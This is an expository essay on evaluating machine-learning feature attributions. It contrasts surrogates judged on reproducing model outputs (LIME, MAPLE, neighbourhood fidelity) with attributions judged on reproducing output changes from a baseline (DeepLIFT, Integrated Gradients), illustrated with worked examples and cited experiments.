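# Function values or changes in function values: what a feature attribution should reproduce

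## What an attribution is asked to reproduce

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It is a list of numbers, one for each input feature (a symptom on a patient's chart, a word in a review, a pixel in a photograph), and each number is meant to show how much its feature mattered to the output. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing these numbers, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

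Choosing among attribution methods requires a standard of success. The usual standard is faithfulness, which means that an attribution should reflect what the model does with the given input. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Its case study is the notice that a US lender must send to an applicant it turns down, giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. If the lender derives those reasons from an attribution, its choice of measure partly determines which reasons count as accurate.

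The disagreement is partly about what an attribution should reproduce. Some hold that a good explanation predicts the model's output at inputs close to the explained one, and others that it predicts how much the output changes when the input changes. In simple cases, these requirements are nearly identical.

### Model, surrogate, baseline

Let f be the model and x the input being explained. The model takes a list of feature values and returns one number. For a classifier, that number is the score of a single class, such as "flu". Many attribution methods treat f as a black box, meaning they only need to feed it inputs and read the outputs.

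A common way to explain a black-box model is to approximate it near the input x with a simpler model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known example. To explain how a model classifies a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original and limiting how many words the formula can use. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with her medical knowledge.

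The linear formula is a surrogate for the model. In full it reads

g(z) = c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

where z is any input near x, each w is the weight of one feature, and c is the intercept, a constant that belongs to no feature. Authors differ in how much notice they take of c. The formula that Ribeiro and colleagues print has no intercept at all. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, whose method also rests on local linear models, carry it as an extra feature with the fixed value 1. It looks like a bookkeeping matter, but a good part of the dispute turns on it.

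Any attribution of this kind depends on two further choices. One is the perturbation distribution, the probability distribution that supplies the altered versions of x. LIME deletes words or greys out patches of an image, while Plumb and colleagues add small random noise to every feature when they test explanations. A surrogate can only match the model where the samples fall, so two people who perturb differently may get different weights from the same model at the same x.

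The other choice is the baseline, a reference input to compare x with. Common baselines are a vector of zeros, the average input, or a blurred copy of an image. The baseline can also be a whole distribution, as in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), which explains the difference between f(x) and the model's average output. Sarpong and Commey show how much the baseline can matter, using a model whose output is the product of two features, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the model's slopes along the straight line from baseline to input, gives each feature half the credit. Against (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature. Neither result is wrong, because each explains the change from a different baseline.

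### Slopes and contributions

An attribution can report a feature's slope or its contribution, and readers easily confuse the two. The slope is the change in output per unit of the feature. Multiplying it by the feature's difference from its baseline value gives the contribution, which therefore depends on how much of the feature is present.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap with two investments. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The second slope is nearly ten times the first, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then, measured from zero, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the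 second $10,000, which reverses the ranking although the model is the same. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second contribution, a slip, since its own total is $115,000.)

In a linear model, multiplying a feature's slope by its distance from the baseline gives its contribution. In a nonlinear model, the slope at the input x may be a poor guide to the contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, describes a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the slope is zero, so an attribution based on slopes gives the feature no credit, even though moving the feature from its baseline accounts for the entire rise. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the opposite failure in a regression test, where plain gradients gave each of three features with linear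 effects a relevance close to 1 throughout. These values measure the model's sensitivity to each feature, not the feature's effect on an individual prediction.

### One model, two accounts

The model f = 50 + 3a − 2b outputs 70 at a = 10 and b = 5. We can explain that value by writing it as 50 + 30 − 10. Explaining a difference requires a baseline to compare against. If the baseline is a = 8 and b = 5, the output there is 64, which leaves a difference of 6 to explain. All of it goes to a, which changed by two units at 3 points each, and b gets nothing because it did not change.

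| What the account covers | Constant | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output, 70 | 50 | 30 | −10 | 70 |
| The difference from a = 8, b = 5 | none | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The difference from a = 0, b = 0 | none | 30 | −10 | 20 |

The slopes, 3 and −2, are the same in every row. The accounts differ in their sums and in how the 50 is handled. The bottom row has the same entries for a and b as the account of the output, because the model returns 50 when both features are zero. With the baseline at a = 8, b = 5, the part left unexplained is 64. The size of the "constant part" of an output therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

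If both accounts are correct and the user knows the current output, they lead to the same prediction. When a rises to 11 and b falls to 4, the full formula gives 75. The slopes alone give a change of 3 + 2 = 5, which a user who knows that the output was 70 can add to get 75. An error in the explanation can affect predicted outputs without affecting predicted changes. If someone has the right slopes but an intercept of 40 instead of 50, every output she predicts from the formula will be ten points too low, while every change she predicts will be exactly right, so whether the explanation is badly wrong or perfect depends on whether it is meant to reproduce outputs or changes.

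### Where the contrast comes from

The contrast in this form goes back to a single sentence in a 2019 paper by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* defines infidelity as the expected squared gap between the output change that an attribution predicts for a perturbation and the change that occurs. In passing, it notes that one could instead require explanations to capture "the function values itself". Its example is the causal local explanation metric of Plumb and colleagues, which scores a surrogate built at x by how well it predicts the model's output at points around x. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues then choose to focus on differences, calling it natural to judge an explanation by how well it captures changes in the function, and offer no argument against the alternative.

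Plumb and colleagues introduce local explanation by asking how the prediction moves if the input moves slightly. Their metric scores predicted outputs, but they did not set out to defend outputs against changes, and they wanted to learn much the same thing from it as Yeh and colleagues did. The two papers are therefore less opposed than the sentence from 2019 suggests, and the positions deserve a fuller account than either paper gives.

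An older distinction uses similar words and can mislead here. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) distinguishes explaining the whole function value from explaining a local variation of it. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) likewise distinguish asking what makes an image a car from asking what makes it more or less a car. They treat the second question as one about slopes at x. One of their ways of answering the first is to find a nearby "root point" where the model's output is zero and add up contributions measured from there. In the vocabulary of Yeh and colleagues, that is a difference from a baseline, with the baseline chosen so that the difference equals the output.

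The linear model shows the effect of such a choice. Its output is zero at a = 0, b = 25. Measured from that point, a contributes 30 and b contributes 40, which sum to 70 with no constant left over. The contribution of b now includes the constant 50, whereas it was −10 when measured from zero.

### "Causal", "local" and "global"

Plumb and colleagues use "causal" in the name of their metric in a narrow sense. They mean that one can change the model's input at will and watch the response, so the effect of an input on the output can be tested by experiment. They say explicitly that the causal structure they are after is in the model's response and not in the data. Suppose a credit model has fields for income and savings. Entering a higher income while leaving savings unchanged shows how the income field affects the score, but not what would happen to an applicant who got a raise, since her savings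 would probably grow too.

*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) credits the 2019 work on feature relevance with formalizing this separation by distinguishing the values fed to the model from the true values of the features. Sarpong and Commey reserve "causal" for the effect of an outside intervention on a feature and warn that most attributions do not measure this effect without further assumptions about how the data arose. These usages conflict only in wording, because no one in the dispute over targets claims that an attribution reveals causes in the world.

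"Local" and "global" are more troublesome because two papers central to the dispute use them for different distinctions. For Plumb and colleagues, a local explanation holds near one input, and a global one holds for all inputs or some well-defined part of them. For Ancona and colleagues, a local attribution is a slope, and a global attribution is a contribution measured from a baseline. Yeh and colleagues say they follow Ancona's usage rather than Plumb's, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also follows Ancona's. Sarpong and Commey call any attribution for a single prediction local. An Integrated Gradients map of one photograph is therefore local in Sarpong and Commey's survey but global in Ancona's paper, an ambiguity that the terms "slope" and "contribution" avoid.

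### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether the two targets differ in substance. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want from explanations, classifies infidelity as a measure of how well one function fits another and states that LIME's explanations are optimal for it. If that were true without qualification, choosing a target would be little more than choosing notation. Shanklin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that an explanation amounts to different claims about the model under different measures, and that different comparisons test those claims. The example with the wrong intercept suggests that whether the targets differ in substance depends on how a surrogate handles its constant, and the exact conditions can be worked out.

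According to Sarpong and Commey, most additive methods decompose the difference between f(x) and the output at the baseline, leaving the baseline's output as an offset that no feature has to account for. A person who asks why her score is 70 may reasonably feel that an account of 6 points does not answer her question. But it may equally be that no feature is responsible for the constant 50, and that dividing it among the features would credit them with points they did not contribute.

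The last dispute, and the one that matters most to users, is whether meeting either target tells anybody how the model behaves. Both measures average over a perturbation distribution, and the change a user has in mind may be nothing like a typical draw from it. One number per feature can also convey only so much. Ancona and colleagues tested whether the attributions of a set of features add up to the change in output from removing the set. They proved that, for the methods they studied, this holds for sets of every size only when the model behaves linearly, which is when an explanation is least needed.

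## The case for reproducing the output itself

A linear surrogate that matches a model's outputs near x can stand in for the model there. Anyone with the formula can calculate its prediction for a nearby input by hand and compare it with the model's output. Judging explanations by outputs is attractive mainly because each explanation gives predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

### LIME's objective

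LIME writes the target directly into the quantity it minimises. To explain a prediction, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the surrogate g with the lowest value of

Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies of x. For each copy, z is the version the model reads, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words or image patches are still present. The bracket being squared is the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's for the same copy. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from x grows, and the width σ sets how fast. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For texts, it is infinite when the formula uses more than K words, so K is a hard limit. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

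The explained input x affects the sum mainly through the weights, and f(x) is not treated specially, so the best surrogate by this standard may still fail to match the model's output at x.

Ribeiro and colleagues aim for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches how the model behaves near the instance. To test faithfulness, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any product review, then counted how many of those features each explanation recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% for both kinds of model. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words, but the test did not compare outputs, so an explanation could score perfectly by including all the right words even if their weights were badly wrong.

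### Testing away from the explained input

Plumb and colleagues complained in 2018 that most explanation systems faced an even weaker test. They write this "standard" metric as

E_x[loss(exp_x(x), f(x))]

where exp_x is the surrogate built at x and E_x is the average over explained inputs. The surrogate and the model meet only at x, the one place where the user already knows the answer. The causal local explanation metric moves the comparison elsewhere:

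E_{x, x′∼p_x}[loss(exp_x(x′), f(x′))]

Here x′ is a new point drawn from p_x, a distribution centred on x. The surrogate is still the one built for x, but it has to predict the model's output at x′.

They argue for the change with an example. A surrogate whose coefficients are all zero and whose intercept is f(x) scores perfectly on the standard metric but explains nothing. For the model f = 50 + 3a − 2b at a = 10 and b = 5, this surrogate is the constant 70, and its error at x is zero. If a and b receive independent noise with standard deviation 1, its expected squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, while the correct formula has zero error in both tests. With slopes ten times as steep, the constant's expected squared error is 1,300, and it grows without limit as the slopes get steeper, even though the error at x stays zero.

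The example proves that a test has to evaluate the surrogate at points other than x, but not whether it should compare outputs or changes in output. The constant surrogate predicts that changing a or b never changes the output, so a test of predicted changes also gives it an error of 13. (The two errors are equal for any surrogate that equals f(x) at x.) Plumb and colleagues object that such a surrogate includes the effects of the active features in the constant instead of giving them coefficients. Their objection is to the missing slopes, which fits their interest in how predictions change. An argument for outputs in particular has to come from surrogates that do not equal f(x) at x.

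Later work has not fully taken into account even the part that the example does prove. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the loss at the explained point and separately reports the surrogate's loss at the five nearest neighbours as "instability". *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) instead computes the root-mean-square error (RMSE) over 50,000 synthetic points around x.

Testing a surrogate at points away from x is also not quite enough if its error isn't compared with a baseline. With noise of 0.1 in the linear example, the constant surrogate has an RMSE of 0.36 on an output of about 70, which looks excellent. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores surrogates by R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for the best possible constant, and negative for anything worse. A surrogate with no coefficients therefore cannot score well just because the model's output changes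 little near x.

### How MAPLE builds its surrogate

LIME generates artificial neighbours of x. MAPLE, which Plumb and colleagues proposed along with their metric, takes neighbours from the training data and uses a random forest to determine which ones count as near. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no splits until they reach a leaf.

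MAPLE first assigns weights to the training points. For each tree, it finds the leaf that contains x and divides one unit of weight equally among the training points in that leaf. It then averages each point's weight over the trees. Suppose there are two trees, and x shares its leaf with four training points in the first tree and with two of those four in the second. The two points in both leaves get a weight of (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.375 each, the other two get 0.125 each, and all remaining training points get zero.

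MAPLE next scores the features, using only the split at the root of each tree. Each feature's score is the total amount by which the root splits on that feature reduced the variation in the outcome, summed over the forest. MAPLE keeps the d highest-scoring features, choosing d by accuracy on held-out data. Finally, it fits a weighted linear regression on those d features plus a constant term, and the coefficients are the explanation.

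MAPLE can be the predictive model itself, in which case its prediction is the value of the local formula at x. To explain another model, MAPLE fits its forest and regression to that model's predictions instead of the true labels. The intercept is then unconstrained, as in LIME, so the surrogate's value at x may differ from f(x).

Using the forest to define the neighbourhood can hide a nearby jump in the output. If the output steps from 0 to 1 at some value of a feature, the trees tend to split exactly there, so the neighbours of x all lie on the same side of the step as x. The regression then fits a flat surface and gives the feature a coefficient of zero. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a zero coefficient ambiguous, and they suggest checking where the weighted training points lie, because a neighbourhood that is lopsided around x is a sign of a nearby jump. The lopsidedness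 showed up clearly in their simulation with a step function. But the surrogate alone would have matched the outputs in its neighbourhood almost perfectly while omitting the jump, the most important fact about the feature.

### The 2018 experiments

Plumb and colleagues compared MAPLE with LIME on eight regression datasets from UCI, a public archive of small benchmark datasets. They rescaled every variable, including the outcome, to mean zero and variance one. For each test point, they drew five nearby points by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to every feature, then computed the RMSE between the surrogate's and the model's predictions at those points. The figures below are averages over 25 trials. An error of 0.2 is a fifth of the outcome's standard deviation.

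| Dataset | Features | LIME explaining MAPLE | MAPLE explaining itself | LIME explaining the regressor | MAPLE explaining the regressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 8 | 0.178 | 0.042 | 0.282 | 0.150 |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.050 | 0.00003 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Housing | 12 | 0.238 | 0.070 | 0.366 | 0.206 |
| Winequality-red | 12 | 0.149 | 0.060 | 0.295 | 0.204 |
| Day | 15 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
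| Music | 70 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| Communities | 103 | 0.409 | 0.130 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.276 | 0.047 | 0.183 | 0.232 |

MAPLE's lead in explaining itself is expected, because its surrogate reproduces its own prediction at x by construction. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, where both methods explain a support vector regressor, a standard nonlinear model that neither resembles. MAPLE has the lower error on seven datasets, though by a small margin on Music and Communities. LIME has the lower error on Crimes, but the difference is not statistically significant.

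Plumb and colleagues then widened the noise to σ = 0.25. MAPLE remained significantly better on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and Winequality-red, but LIME became significantly better on Communities, Crimes and Music, the three datasets with the most features. They argue that 0.25 is unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions. They may be right, but the same reasoning is a problem for any fixed σ, because the typical distance between x and a noisy copy is about σ times the square root of the number of features. By this measure, the neighbourhood for Crimes at σ = 0.1 (roughly 1.0) was wider than the one for Autompgs at σ = 0.25 (roughly 0.7).

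These results are old and come from small datasets, and they provide little evidence about which explainer to use today. They are still interesting because changing the perturbation distribution reversed the ranking of two methods on Communities and Music, while the model, the data and the target stayed the same.

### Fidelity as a training penalty

If outputs are the right target, one can also train models that a linear surrogate will match. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, do this with a method called ExpO. They rename the score at a single x, with squared loss, neighbourhood fidelity:

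F(f, g, N_x) = E_{x′∼N_x}[(g(x′) − f(x′))²]

N_x is the distribution of neighbours, and lower values are better. Shrinking N_x to the single point x gives point fidelity, the older test.

During training, ExpO samples points around each training input, runs the current model on them, fits a linear formula to the outputs by least squares, and adds the mean squared residual to the model's loss. The model can lower this penalty by becoming more nearly linear in each neighbourhood, but it need not become flat, because even a steep linear function leaves no residual. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of features, so the paper also offers a faster version that perturbs one randomly chosen feature at a time.

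On seven regression datasets, with 20 trials each, the penalty often improved fidelity by more than half, and at worst by about a quarter. LIME's neighbourhood fidelity score, where lower is better, fell from 0.140 to 0.057 on the housing data and from 0.033 to 0.0025 on the wine data. Predictive accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

In the same results, LIME's point fidelity and neighbourhood fidelity are almost equal for normally trained models: 0.040 and 0.041 on Autompgs, 0.100 and 0.110 on Communities, and 0.140 for both on Housing. The surrogate already had nearly all of this error at x, and moving away from x added very little. Plumb and colleagues ran LIME with its default neighbourhood, which need not match the one they used for testing. A surrogate fitted over a broader region can easily match how the model's output changes near x while giving values that are too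 high or too low. Most of the measured error seems to be of this kind, and if so, a test of predicted changes from x would not have detected most of it. Someone who wants outputs reproduced will call this a real fault, since the formula gives the wrong number for the very case it explains, though the obvious reply is that the user already has the model's output for that case.

A user study also tested ExpO, and such studies are rarer than fidelity scores and more informative. Sixty people were recruited online, and 54 remained after data cleaning. They tried to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at each step, and received a new explanation after every step. Each participant worked with a normally trained model and an ExpO-trained model side by side. They needed 11.45 steps on average with the normal model and 8.00 with the ExpO model. Twenty-eight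 participants found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 chose the normal model's, and 15 had no preference.

The explanations in the study showed only the size of each feature's expected effect, so participants were using slopes. The result suggests that lowering the error in outputs can also make predicted changes more useful. However, the study compared two models with the same kind of explanation, so it cannot show that an output score picks better explanations than a score based on changes would. A few participants preferred the normal model because its price sometimes jumped into the target range by luck.

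The paper's own account of fidelity also leans towards changes. It says the goal of local explanation is to predict how the output would change if the input were perturbed. For images, it rejects fidelity because the difference between two sets of pixel values has no clear meaning, so explaining the difference between f(x) and f(x′) makes no sense. The workshop version, by Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), opens with a man who wants to know how to improve his loan application after a model has rejected it.

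### Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity

Adding noise to every feature separately produces odd inputs. A house may gain two bedrooms and lose a third of its floor area. The model has seen nothing like it, its output there may be erratic, and a surrogate that fits such points well may fit real houses worse. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, respond by swapping the roles of the two points. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity takes a real input x, builds a surrogate there and tests it at a noisy neighbour. Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF) takes a real input x as the test point, draws a neighbour x′, builds the surrogate at x′ and tests it back at x:

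MNF = E_{x∼D} E_{x′∼N_x}[(f(x) − g_{x′}(x))²]

D is the data distribution. Every comparison of outputs now happens at a realistic input.

Li and colleagues use MNF to prove something about the model as well as the explanation. With high probability, and leaving out small terms,

error on new data ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × MNF on new data + 4 × MNF on training data + complexity term

So if a model fits its training data and simple surrogates can match it, it should also predict well on unseen cases. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for a surrogate that gives outputs. The error on the left compares the model's outputs with true labels, and a list of slopes alone gives no output to compare with a label.

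The bound is useful only if its complexity term is small. That term contains a factor ρ, which measures how little the neighbourhoods of the training points overlap. It equals 1 when all m neighbourhoods coincide and √m when none overlap. The rest of the term shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so with no overlap the two factors cancel and more data does not reduce the term. Wide neighbourhoods keep ρ low but are harder for a linear formula to fit, which raises MNF.

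To test whether an intermediate neighbourhood width could work, Li and colleagues trained neural networks on several UCI regression datasets and varied the width. In some settings, ρ grew only as about m^0.2 before MNF rose sharply, which would let the complexity term fall at roughly m^−0.3. In *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, a later article for a general audience, Nagarajan and Li (2021) put the workable width at around σ = 1 with standardised features, ten times the width in the main MAPLE tests. They concede that the bounds become prohibitively large for high-dimensional data, because practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap.

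A companion theorem covers methods such as MAPLE that build all their surrogates from one finite dataset and can overfit it. It bounds MNF on new data by MNF on the old data plus the same kind of complexity term. In the experiments, surrogates fit the data used to build them better than held-out data, and on most datasets the gap narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened. Surrogates for very small neighbourhoods therefore look accurate partly because each has so few points to fit. Both theorems concern averages over inputs, so neither guarantees that the surrogate built for a particular loan applicant is accurate.

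### What a user gains from outputs

A surrogate with a constant can answer questions about thresholds. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 72, and the model f = 50 + 3a − 2b gives an applicant 70. She needs one more unit of a to be approved. The surrogate with the wrong intercept of 40 gives her 60 and implies that she needs four more units. Comparing its outputs with the model's would reveal this mistake. The constant's advantage disappears once she knows her current score.

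Ribeiro and colleagues tested this kind of use in an experiment. They labelled a random quarter of the features in a set of reviews untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed the model's classification. A simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME, the user removed the untrustworthy features from the linear formula and distrusted the prediction if the formula's classification changed. LIME did better than the three alternatives on both datasets and for all four classifiers. Part of its advantage came from having a formula to compute with, since two of the alternatives gave no sizes for the features' contributions and their simulated users had to distrust any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy feature.

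Another claimed advantage is that reproducing outputs requires no baseline. That holds for MAPLE, and for any surrogate fitted to noisy copies of x, because the output at a point doesn't depend on a comparison with another point. It is less true of LIME. When every entry of z′ is zero, all the words are deleted or all the image patches are grey, and the surrogate's output is its intercept. Each weight is the effect of keeping a word rather than deleting it. The blank text or grey image is therefore a baseline in effect, and a different fill colour could give different weights.

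The strongest practical argument for reproducing the output is that a surrogate, given with the region where it should hold, can be checked against other people's results. If a bank gives one applicant a formula and says it covers similar applicants, a similar applicant whose outcome differs from the formula's prediction is evidence against it. This check doesn't require knowing the first applicant's baseline or running the model again.

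### Neighbourhood size and the cost of checking

The region is also where this approach is weakest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, point out that an explanation whose region contains only x can have zero error but is worthless, while one that covers every input has to replace the model. They do not claim to know the right size in between, and they treat size as a property of an explanation rather than a measure of its quality. Good fidelity therefore depends on the choice of neighbourhood, just as the explanation of a difference depends on the choice of baseline.

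The effect of the choice varies. In the MAPLE experiments it reversed the ranking on two datasets, but on the housing data Plumb and colleagues found that LIME's error rose only slowly as they widened the test neighbourhood. LIME's fits also vary because it samples neighbours at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in training its explanations.

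Matching outputs across a whole neighbourhood may also be more than a user needs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) distinguishes fidelity error, the average loss over all neighbours, from relevance error, the average loss over only the neighbours that the linear explanation scores the same as x. Fidelity error is a weighted sum of the relevance error and the average loss on the other neighbours, so a low fidelity error limits the relevance error, but loosely. If a tenth of the neighbours share the score of x, a fidelity error of 0.05 guarantees only that the relevance error is at most 0.5. A low relevance error does not guarantee a low fidelity error, so selecting explanations by fidelity can reject some that have a very low relevance error.

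Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's main result concerns how much data an outside auditor needs to verify a model's explanations. The auditor, perhaps a group of job applicants pooling their letters, has a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation. Each explanation consists of a region and a simple classifier meant to match the model there. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations disagree with the model on more than some tolerable share of their region. The natural method is to count the disagreements among the other sampled cases that fall inside each region.

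This fails when the regions are so small that they contain no other cases. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditing procedure, there are models and explanations for which a sample much smaller than 1/λ gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also describe an auditor that succeeds with a sample proportional to 1/λ, so the required sample size is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

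Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg then show how small λ can get. Their example places the data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that is valid within a ball either is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in that ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 features and less than one in a billion with 20. The spheres are artificial, but they expect image explanations to be similarly narrow in practice, since the linear formula behind a heat map of one photograph would hardly classify any other photograph correctly.

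The result is severe for outsiders who cannot query the model, but much less so for anyone who can. Plumb and colleagues assumed query access, which lets an auditor test as many points inside a region as she likes. If she can generate realistic inputs, a few hundred points would be enough to estimate the surrogate's error rate there to within several percentage points, however small the region. Requiring an attribution to reproduce changes in the output instead would not make the outsider's task easier, because a recorded change also requires a second case close to the first.

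Attributions based on Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a difference in output among the features, cannot be audited this way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave them out because it is unclear what region such an explanation covers or what classifier it implies. Auditing a surrogate that reproduces outputs may take more data than anyone has, but it is clear which observations would count against it.

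## The case for reproducing changes in the output

A wrong output shows that a surrogate has an error somewhere, but not which feature the error involves. The model f = 50 + 3a − 2b returns 70 at a = 10 and b = 5. So do the formulas 50 + 2a and 45 + 5b, although they give a and b different effects. These differences appear in the outputs only when an input changes. When b rises to 6, the model's output falls to 68, while 45 + 5b gives 75 and 50 + 2a still gives 70.

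A feature attribution has one number for each feature and none for the constant. Scoring it on outputs means adding a constant, so the score depends partly on a number that is not in the attribution. Scoring it on changes in the output avoids this, because the constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also argues from how people assign blame. We judge whether something is a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. On this view, the question of how much an applicant's income mattered to her score is incomplete without another income to compare it with.

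### Differences from one baseline

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early preprint on the attribution method DeepLIFT, required contributions to add up to a difference and named the property "summation to δ". Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, kept it as summation-to-delta:

C₁ + C₂ + … + C_d = f(x) − f(r)

Here r is a reference input, the paper's term for a baseline, and Cᵢ is the part of the output difference that DeepLIFT attributes to feature i. The method runs the network on both x and r and records the difference in each neuron's activation. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's difference among the neurons that feed it. In a linear layer, a neuron's share is its weight times its own difference. At a nonlinearity with a single input, DeepLIFT's basic rule uses the ratio of differences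 Δy/Δx, whereas a gradient method would use the slope at x. The sum rule therefore applies to hidden neurons as well as the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues use two tiny networks to motivate finite differences. One computes 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), another function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Gradients give the inputs no credit on the flat part. Changing one input at a time also gives them no credit at i₁ = i₂ = 1, because setting either to zero leaves the output unchanged, even though the output is 1 higher than at (0, 0). DeepLIFT gives each input half of that rise.

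The other network computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, and multiplying the slope by the input credits x with 10.01 and the constant with −10. These sum to the output, and the linear surrogate x − 10 is exact above the threshold. But at x = 9.99 both contributions are zero, so moving the input by 0.02 changes the contribution of x by about 10. If contributions are measured as differences from a reference of zero, x contributes 0.01 at the first input and 0 at the second. This is perhaps the best small example for the position, because it shows that an attribution can reproduce the output exactly and still mislead anyone who wants to know what x did.

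A user who wants the output can still recover it by adding f(r), the output at the reference, to the sum of the attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) rewrites DeepLIFT as a linear formula with f(r) as its constant. Each variable in the formula is 1 if a feature has its actual value and 0 if it has its reference value.

In Integrated Gradients, the corresponding property is completeness. The contribution of feature i is

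IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. At each point on the line, every feature's slope times its movement gives its part in the output's rate of change. Adding up a rate of change over the whole line gives the total change, so the contributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* presents completeness as a check that the accounting is comprehensive. It considers the property clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as in setting an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top class.

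Completeness is a weak requirement. An attribution that gives the whole difference to a feature the model doesn't use would satisfy it, and sensible methods can satisfy it and still disagree. For example, suppose the model is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of its two inputs, and the input is (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises by 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value moves the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Here the feature that moves last produces the whole rise, and each feature moves last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

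The same paper shows that the contributions have the same sum along any path, straight or not, on which the features move steadily from baseline to input. Each feature's share of that sum often depends on the path. DeepLIFT's shares can also differ between two networks that compute the same function, because the chain rule for slopes does not hold in general for finite differences. Ancona and colleagues found that the contributions from DeepLIFT's basic rule no longer add up to the change in output when a network multiplies the outputs of neurons together, as in the gates of LSTMs, a type of network for text.

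### Sets of features

Ancona and colleagues tightened the requirement by testing every set of features of a given size. An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features,

(sum of their contributions) = f(x) − f(x with those n features set to the baseline)

When n is the total number of features, this property is completeness. When n is 1, each contribution must equal the change in output from removing that feature alone, which is what occlusion computes. Requiring the property for every n would rule out most nonsensical attributions. A feature that has no effect on the output would have to get zero, and the contributions of two features that act together would have to add up to the change in output from removing both.

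These requirements can conflict. At i₁ = i₂ = 1 in the saturating network above, removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so Sensitivity-1 requires both contributions to be 0. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the contributions to sum to 1, which two zeros can't do. The proof that exact agreement for feature sets of every size requires a linear model uses the same conflict between single features and pairs.

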